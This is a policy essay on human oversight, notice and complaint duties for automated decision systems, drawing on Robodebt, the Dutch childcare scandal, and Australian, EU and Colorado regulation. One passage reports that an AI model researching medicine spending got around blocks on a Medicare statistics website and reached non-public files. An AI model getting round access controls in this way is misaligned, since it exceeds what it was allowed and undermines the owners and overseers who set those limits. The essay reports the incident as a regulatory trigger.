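A clear explanation would have helped many people. If the letter had said "we divided your A$26,000 by 26 and assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight", the woman would have seen the mistake at once. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) makes the same point about the real letters, which didn't give the basis for the debt, so people could not tell whether it was wrong. But an explanation would not have helped people who never got the letter, and those who did would still have had to find old payslips. It probably wouldn't have ended the scheme either, since newspapers had reported the averaging problem by January 2017 and the department kept averaging until November 2019.

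A working complaint process could have ended Robodebt much earlier if one successful complaint had led the department to re-examine every debt calculated the same way. Some people had won at the tribunal by February 2017. If the department had stopped averaging income then, up to about four fifths of the 526,000 people affected might have been spared. The roughly 100,000 who already had averaged debts would still have faced the demands and penalties. No complaint process can protect the first people harmed by a system that sends 20,000 letters a week.

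Of the three duties, only human oversight could have prevented most of the false debts from the start. An officer following the old procedure would have asked the woman's employer for her pay records, seen that she earned nothing after December and closed the file. Simcock, Godfrey and colleagues similarly argue in *Discussion Paper Submission* (2023) that manual review of the notices would probably have eased many of the problems. Officers could not have checked 866,857 cases, so the department would have had to select the cases most likely to involve overpayments, as it had done before. It would have recovered only slightly less money, because the earlier reviews had probably already found most of what people owed for those years.

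But putting a person into the process would not have been enough. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the inquiry's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Yet in 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when a recipient did not reply. An officer who has to apply a false assumption will produce the same false debt as a computer, but more slowly. Before Robodebt, people were protected because officers had to find out what recipients had really earned and could drop the case if the evidence was missing.

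Even with good oversight, people who did owe money would have received notices they could not understand, and the Ombudsman could still have been deceived about the rules the officers were applying.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefits in advance and checked afterwards whether parents qualified. Unlike Robodebt, its system used a model that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. For several years, one of the factors in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

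Officials reviewed the files the model flagged, but they were not told why it had flagged them. This made automation bias more likely and left the officials unable to test the suspicion. If the screen had shown "not a Dutch national" as a reason, an official could at least have objected that citizenship is no evidence of fraud.

Parents often could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong. Objections could take much longer than the legal deadlines allowed, while the administration stopped payments and collected the alleged debts. It also read the law very strictly. If a parent received €9,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the childcare costs, the administration could reclaim the whole €9,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in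 December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

Better oversight of the model would have reduced the discrimination, especially if someone had compared how often it flagged Dutch and foreign parents. It would not have helped the parent with the missing €300, because a careful official would have confirmed that the proof was missing. She needed a reviewer who could limit the repayment to €300. Of the three duties, complaint handling could therefore have prevented the worst financial harm, but only if reviewers had been free to reject the strict reading of the law. Nationality would still have influenced whom officials investigated, because parents can't complain about a factor nobody has told them about.

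People who have just lost their income also struggle to get a complaint heard. Carney cites the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, who blames the failure to control automated welfare systems on complex redress procedures and a lack of legal aid, among other things. Bouwmeester also mentions political pressure for strict conditions on benefits, a pressure that complaints offices cannot remove.

### Was the policy the real fault?

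That pressure supports a serious objection to this whole analysis. If ministers want to recover as much money as possible and officials are willing to hide legal advice, blaming missing phone numbers and poor explanations may seem naive. On this view, procedural duties would only have made the administration of bad policies more orderly, and the governments needed lawful and humane policies instead.

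For Robodebt, the objection is partly right. Several procedures that should have stopped the scheme already existed, and officials evaded them. But the law itself was not the problem. Parliament had tied benefits to actual fortnightly income so that people would get help when they earned little, and averaging defeated that purpose. Making the department prove each debt would have enforced the policy Parliament had chosen. Individual recipients who challenged their debts eventually exposed the illegality.

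The objection is stronger in the Dutch case, where the courts accepted the harsh rule as law for years. Britain's main welfare payment, Universal Credit, is another example. It can fluctuate sharply for people with irregular earnings because the system counts income when they receive it rather than when they earn it. Carney recounts that the government refused to change the system despite adverse findings, and that the argument that rebuilding it would cost too much prevailed. Claimants who know exactly how the system works can still face these fluctuations.

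Carney imagines a scheme with every feature of Robodebt except its illegality. He doubts that anything short of a change of government would have ended it under the rules in force at the time. A court ruling on a point of law finally stopped Robodebt, and judges would have had much weaker grounds to stop a lawful scheme, even one with a blatant factual error.

Procedural duties can't fix a cruel law, but they can show how many people it hurts, which helps those who want to change it, and they can stop an agency from being harsher than the law allows. They can do this only if they bind the agency even when it would rather continue. In Robodebt, Human Services received correct rulings from the tribunal but was able to apply each one only to the case it decided.

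### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations in July 2023. It called for a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated systems.

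The biggest reform so far is a 2024 law that replaced the old tribunal with a new Administrative Review Tribunal. Its leaders can refer a fault that affects many people to ministers, department heads or the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that the government revived. The agency then has three months to report what it has done. A senior panel can also hear important cases, and other tribunal members must take its rulings into account. Carney thinks these changes stop agencies from evading review as Human Services did.

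The referral power has had one early trial. In 2024 the old tribunal found that the welfare authorities had apparently assigned a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights. The department paused recovering similar debts fairly quickly, and the new tribunal referred the problem that December. The council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. The affected people got some relief, but the law does not guarantee that a department will correct a fault after a referral. The tribunal can also refer only the faults it sees, and because one wrong decision in 2,000 reaches it, a fault could go unnoticed for a long time.

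According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has also implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations to require every Cabinet proposal to indicate whether it needs new legislation and to give agencies a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman's investigations. These measures address the deceptions that allowed Robodebt to continue.

Transparency has improved less. The privacy rule that starts on 10 December 2026 may require a future scheme to disclose that it uses a computer program, but not how the program calculates a debt. The government also rejected the recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, and this secrecy could still hide the method.

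The general framework for automated decisions had not become law by late 2026. The government was consulting on it around the start of 2025, when *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (Sacher and Santow, 2025) proposed two rules in response to Robodebt. People should not be held responsible for errors caused by an automated system, and an agency that discovers such an error should have to notify everyone affected. The paper also recommended a legal amendment to confirm that an automated decision counts as a "decision". A court held in 2018 that the term requires a mental process, which casts doubt on whether people can challenge a computer's decision under the main judicial review statute.

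In July 2026 ministers still listed the framework as something they intended to develop, according to Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities* (2026). Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require risk assessments, notice, meaningful explanations and a human override for high-risk systems, and give the Ombudsman power to audit them, according to the machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The bill is unlikely to pass without government support.

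Compensation has moved faster. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for Robodebt's victims. In September Parliament passed a law (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026) exempting the payments from tax and from the income test for benefits. According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the exemption was expected to help about 125,000 people. Without it, the welfare system might have counted the compensation as income.

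Another automated welfare system has had similar trouble. The "targeted compliance framework" penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, for example by cancelling their payments. In 2024 the government began suspending the framework's harshest penalties because of IT errors and failures to follow social security law. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the employment department confirmed in October 2026 that some of these penalties would resume later that month, with IT changes and better staff training. Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions, which date back to April 2022. Carney notes that the tribunal did not detect these decisions.

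## Whether the duties should be required by law

A lender could hire competent reviewers, write honest refusal letters and correct its mistakes without being legally required to. Since 2024, Australia has asked organisations to do much of this voluntarily. Supporters of making the duties mandatory argue that too few organisations will do so, because the people who benefit from the three duties do not decide whether to pay for them.

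### The case for compulsion

People affected by an AI system rarely choose it. A loan applicant chooses a lender, mostly by its interest rate, and the lender chooses the software. She can go to another lender, but it may use the same system. Someone who depends on a welfare agency has no alternative, so this part of the argument for requiring the duties by law is much stronger for public bodies than for lenders.

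The applicant also can't see how well the system works. If one lender reviews its refusals carefully and another has officers simply sign them, their letters may look identical. The careful lender gains few customers from its reviews but has to recover their cost. Disclosing that it uses AI may even lose it business, since people in Schilke and Reimann's experiments trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who didn't.

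Most individual losses are too small to justify the cost of suing. If a wrongful refusal costs the applicant $5,000 and she has an even chance of winning, her claim is worth $2,500 before legal fees, which could easily exceed that. A class action spreads the fees, as it did for Robodebt's victims, but people must first discover that the same fault harmed them all. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists problems with existing protections, including a lack of transparency, the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm and the lack of an effective remedy.

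All this matters more because the lender bears only part of the cost of its errors. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the lender $300 in lost profit and the applicant $5,000, a review costs $30, and officers correct 80% of the errors they review. If the lender counts only its own losses, it should review a refusal only when the chance of error is above 12.5%. If it also counted the applicant's losses, it should review any refusal with a chance of error above about 0.7%. A refusal with a 3% chance of being wrong would therefore go out unreviewed, although a $30 review would prevent about $127 of expected harm.

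A lender loses its own money on wrongly approved loans, however, so it has a good reason to look for them without a law (though a borrower who can't keep up the payments suffers too). The argument for requiring the duties by law is strongest where the harm from an error falls on somebody other than the organisation that made it.

### Does existing law already cover the harm?

Opponents argue that existing law is mostly sufficient. The Australian Government (2026) took this position in April 2026, citing its laws on privacy, administrative decisions, online safety, corporations, intellectual property, workplaces, consumer protection and discrimination. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until reviews showed where existing law fell short. It wanted AI-specific rules only as a last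 resort.

Existing law covers much of the car-loan applicant's case. Privacy law requires the lender to take reasonable steps to keep her records accurate. Penalising people who return from parental leave may amount to indirect sex discrimination. If the lender's chatbot misled her about the loan, she may have a claim under consumer protection law.

But these laws mostly forbid bad outcomes and leave the people affected to discover them. The applicant can ask for a correction only if she learns that the lender recorded 4 months instead of 36, and she can allege discrimination only if somebody compares her with other applicants. Robodebt broke existing law from the start and still ran for four years. The three duties would make it easier to find and undo harms that the law already forbids, though they would forbid few new ones, so pointing to existing laws isn't enough to show that the duties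 are unnecessary.

The government's position has also shifted. In *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, Fraser (2026), a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, writes that the consultation behind the guardrails found existing law inadequate, and criticises the government for later relying on that law without acknowledging the contradiction. Fraser also notes that the Treasury concluded in October 2025 that consumer law was basically fit to deal with AI. That finding gives the opponents some support, but consumer law is of little use to a person who doesn't know why a lender refused her.

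### One list for very different systems

Another objection is that a single list of duties will be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. A manufacturer of medical software may already have to pass a safety assessment, and a second one for AI could repeat much of the work. Guardrail 7 sets no deadline for answering complaints, which is too lax for a home buyer who needs an answer within days.

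The 2024 consultation paper set out three ways to impose the guardrails. Parliament could add them to existing laws one sector at a time, define them once in a framework law and amend other laws to apply them, or pass a single Act for the whole economy. A Senate committee recommended the single Act in November 2024. *Dissenting report*, by opposition Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds, held that AI policy should protect cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offers for jobs and productivity. The consumer organisation CHOICE wanted a new commissioner to enforce the guardrails.

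The EU started with a single law, the AI Act, and is now adjusting it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where product safety laws already protect people equally well, so that the matching AI duties can be limited. The EU also moved machinery almost entirely out of the AI Act and into machinery safety law.

These adjustments deal with overlap, but not with gaps such as tenant screening, which the EU's high-risk list doesn't name. A framework law seems the best answer to the objection. It could require notice, competent review and a correction for every serious decision, and let sector regulators set the deadlines. The financial regulator could set a deadline of two days for home loans, for example, and the health regulator a different one for hospital treatment. Sector regulators would still need a common minimum,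 because otherwise the duties would be weakest in the sectors with the weakest regulators.

### The risk of compliance on paper

Legal requirements give organisations a reason to produce documents that show compliance, whether or not they have changed their practices. New York's experience supports this concern, because the state comptroller's auditors found many potential violations among companies that had published their bias audits.

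Voluntary duties have the same problem, since a company can publish an empty promise that nobody checks. It is better to write duties that somebody can test. A lender told to "assign a competent overseer" may just add a name to an organisational chart. A requirement to "plant known errors in the overseer's files every quarter and keep the results" is harder to fake, though the lender would still choose the errors unless an outsider did.

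The EU has made compliance with one duty harder to test. The AI Act used to require developers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Since July 2026 they need only "take measures to support" that understanding, and they don't have to guarantee any level of it. A lender could probably comply by showing staff a slide presentation once a year. The separate and more important duty to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems remains.

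### How Australia set the guardrails aside

The Australian government dropped the three duties without a public debate about them. According to Fraser, the proposal came from two and a half years of consultation and expert advice under the industry minister, Ed Husic, and "evaporated" after Tim Ayres replaced him in May 2025.

The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* explains that, in place of mandatory guardrails, the National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing regulators, advised by a new AI Safety Institute. The government's April 2026 reply to the Senate committee addresses the recommendation for a dedicated Act in a chapter on safety and regulation. It says that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and that the institute "will not be a regulator". The institute received A$29.8 million over four years.

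In July 2026 the government took a new approach that differed from the guardrails. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, set up an Office of AI in his own department, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. He also promised mandatory Australian AI Standards. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* lists commitments on copyright and data centres among these standards and reports that legislation was expected early in 2027.

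The promise grew after an incident with an OpenAI model. On 18 June, the model was researching public spending on medicines when it got around blocks on a Medicare statistics website and reached non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Albanese said it obtained no personal details. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026).

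On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies, meaning the developers of the most advanced models. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them. The companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
2. identify and reduce major risks from their models
3. report incidents to the government
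4. let independent evaluators assess their models
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
6. adapt as standards and technology change.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant" penalties, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. EconoTimes reports that the government had not set the penalty amounts or a date for introducing the bill.

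The plan's six obligations don't include oversight of individual decisions, notice to the people affected or a way for them to complain. A frontier company's published framework would describe how it manages its model's dangers, but a loan applicant couldn't learn from it whether a lender had used a model to score her. Incident reports would go to the government. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that companies that only deploy AI are not the main target and remain under existing law. The developer of the lender's scoring model would also fall outside the plan, because it isn't a frontier model.

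A planned framework for automated decisions by federal agencies is the closest item on the Australian Government's agenda to the three duties. It is one of five priorities in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which ministers announced jointly in July. The law firm Lander & Rogers expects the framework to help clarify what human oversight agencies need and how people can understand or challenge decisions. Because it covers only federal agencies, it would help someone with a false welfare debt but not someone a bank had turned down. Two other priorities, privacy and consumer law, could reach private companies. Ministers promised to consult on privacy and to examine options for consumer law.

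Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made more than 40 recommendations in late November. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that several concern workers, and that the committee wants employers to consult them before introducing AI tools. The government has not yet decided which recommendations to accept.

The government announced duties for frontier developers about two months after it learned of a breach that exposed no personal details. It has had the Robodebt inquiry's recommendation on automated decisions since July 2023. Frontier models may well come to pose greater dangers than scoring software, so it is defensible to move quickly on them. But the harm from an ordinary lending model needs different rules, and the government is not moving quickly on those.

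### Europe's new dates

The EU kept the duties but postponed most of those for high-risk systems. According to the amending regulation, this was because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready and compliance costs were higher than expected. The wording of Article 14, on oversight, and Article 26, on deployers' duties, is unchanged.

Most of the notice article, Article 50, was not delayed. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, stresses that its duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Only the duty to mark synthetic content has a later date, and only for systems already on sale:

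| Duty | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | 50(1) | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic content, for systems first sold on or after 2 August 2026 | 50(2) | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic content, for systems already on the market | 50(2) | 2 December 2026 |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | 50(3) | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and certain published text | 50(4) | 2 August 2026 |
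| Oversight and notice of decisions, for listed uses such as credit scoring | 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight, for AI in regulated products | 14 and 26 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for listed uses were due in August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. At 500 wrong decisions a month, a European lender like the one in the example would make 8,000 during the delay. Those applicants still have their rights under the GDPR. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a delay of a year for AI in regulated products.

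Some systems may be exempt for much longer. The AI Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of the same system. If the software company sells its credit-scoring system to one lender in November 2027, it can sell the same design to fifty more in 2028, and none of them would have to meet the high-risk duties until the design changed significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private companies have no final deadline.

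The EU made this exemption to spare companies from redesigning and recertifying products they had lawfully sold. That is sensible for a physical machine, but it suits oversight and notice poorly, because they depend mostly on what the lender does. A lender can write a better letter without changing the software. The EU could have exempted old systems from the design requirements and still applied the deployer's duties to everyone on the same day.

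Deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. This makes oversight easier because a lender can compare refusal rates between groups it previously had difficulty identifying. But deployers are not required to do this, so a lender that would rather not know the results can skip the comparison.

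### Colorado's appeal with human review

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that came close to combining the three duties. It would have required organisations that used high-risk AI for important decisions, such as those on loans and jobs, to notify people, explain unfavourable results, let people correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

The law was due to start in February 2026. Legislators postponed it to June and then amended it. The amended version, which includes the data rights for bank customers described earlier, starts on 1 January 2027. The original law never took effect, so nobody obtained a human review under it.

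Australia, too, will soon require notice without oversight or complaint handling, since its rule on privacy policies starts on 10 December. In the EU, the chatbot notice duty took effect on time, but the oversight duties were delayed. Notice costs the least to comply with, which is probably why lawmakers find it the easiest of the three duties to keep. But telling an applicant that a computer scored her hardly helps her if she can't get anyone to review the score.

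### Dividing the duties between developer and deployer

A sensible rule gives each duty to the company that can carry it out at the lowest cost. The software company knows where its model performs badly and can build in an override, logs and a notice once for all its customers. The lender knows the applicant, employs the officers and can grant the loan. Neither can do the other's part well. Guardrail 7 is weak because it leaves the developer out of complaints.

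The amended AI Act clarifies what a developer must do for a customer that takes over its role. If the lender buys a general document-reading system and turns it into a credit-scoring system, the lender becomes the provider in law. The original developer must then cooperate closely, hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the lender targeted access for testing. The developer can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A developer that breaches the duty to cooperate can now be fined.

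This rule doesn't help a lender that uses a finished scoring system, because the lender hasn't become a provider. Yet the lender needs much the same help when an applicant complains that the model misread her parental leave. Lawmakers could extend the duty so that a developer must answer a deployer's question about a disputed decision within a fixed time, and must warn its other customers if it finds a fault. Without this extension, the lender depends on its contract, and a credit union with two loan officers has little power to negotiate its terms.

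However the law divides the duties, the applicant should be able to complain to the lender about everything, including faults in the software. The same should be true when the lender hires a contractor to handle complaints.

### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

There are few official cost estimates. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It estimated that human oversight would cost deployers €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Australia has published no estimate for its frontier plan, according to EconoTimes.

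The oversight figure looks far too low for a busy lender. At €30 a review, it would pay for between about 170 and 270 reviews a year. The lender in the earlier example, whose officers read the refused home loans and a sample of the rest, needs 2,400 reviews a month, or 28,800 a year. These would cost €864,000, or about €7 for each of its 120,000 annual applications. If officers correct 80% of the 215 errors in the cases they read each month, the lender pays about €420 per corrected error, ignoring any correct decisions they wrongly change. That expense is worthwhile if the error would lose somebody their home, but not if it would cost them €50.

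Review costs rise and fall with the number of applications, so they needn't hurt a small firm more than a large one. Fixed costs are harder on small firms because they are spread over fewer applications. If documentation and an annual audit cost €10,000, the lender pays about 8 cents per application, while the credit union, with 2,400 applications a year, pays more than €4. This is the strongest version of the small-business objection, but it applies far more to documentation and audits than to the three duties.

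Exempting small firms would spare them the cost of complying, but it would leave the people they refuse without these protections. A wrongful refusal does the same harm whatever the size of the firm, and the Australian government says that 40% of small and medium-sized businesses have adopted AI. The EU reduces the paperwork instead. Small developers and companies that have just outgrown that category may use a simplified form for technical documentation and a quality system proportionate to their size, but they must still provide the required level of protection.

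Fines also depend on company size. For some breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small firm with a turnover of €10 million could therefore pay at most €300,000, while a large one with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million.

The most useful relief for deployers would be for the developer to do the fixed work, such as documenting the software, once for all of them. For example, with invented figures, if fifty credit unions each spent €10,000 documenting the same software, they would spend €500,000 in total. If the developer did it for €30,000 and passed on the cost, each would pay €600. A regulator could also provide a free template for the refusal letter, which would help a small lender more than an exemption from sending one.

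### Matching the enforcement to the duty

A regulator is well placed to enforce a duty to give notice, because it can see notices from outside the company. The Australian privacy regulator already inspects privacy policies without waiting for a complaint, and fixed penalties suit such breaches because nobody has to prove harm. A private right to sue over a missing notice would be less useful, because most people who didn't receive the notice would have lost nothing, and companies would pay for legal disputes over wording.

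Oversight is much harder to see, and lawsuits are a poor way to enforce it. Suppose a lender's hurried officers catch 20 of every 100 wrongful refusals, while competent officers with enough time would catch 60. The hurried officers miss 80, and competent officers would have caught 40 of those. Each of the 80 applicants can therefore show only an even chance that proper oversight would have helped her. Civil courts usually require proof that the carelessness more likely than not caused the applicant's loss, so all 80 could lose, even though it harmed 40 of them.

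An auditor can plant errors in the files of a lender's officers and count how many the officers catch, which gives evidence of their performance that no single applicant could provide. But the company usually pays the auditor, and some of the audits published in New York reveal little. The regulator should therefore repeat a few audits itself each year and be able to make the lender suspend a system when its overseers perform badly.

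Complaint handling is the duty best suited to private enforcement, because the applicant knows whether anyone answered her and what she lost. The law could give her a fixed sum, say $500, whenever a lender misses its deadline to respond, so she wouldn't need a lawyer to prove her loss. A reviewer or an outside dispute body should decide whether the refusal was right. Courts are too slow and expensive for most loan disputes, though applicants should still be able to go to one.

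A lender that ignores all of these duties needs a different penalty. The EU's AI Office can now fine companies under its supervision up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day they withhold information it has formally demanded. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 million, that is up to about €13,700 a day, which would make withholding information expensive. These powers mainly cover AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group and those that are part of the largest platforms and search engines, so an ordinary lender answers to a national authority instead.

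Equality bodies can help with faults that no individual can see. The amended AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through the national AI regulator, which must request it from the developer or deployer where necessary. An equality body that suspects that a lender's model penalises parental leave could use this power without waiting for any applicant to work out why the lender refused her.
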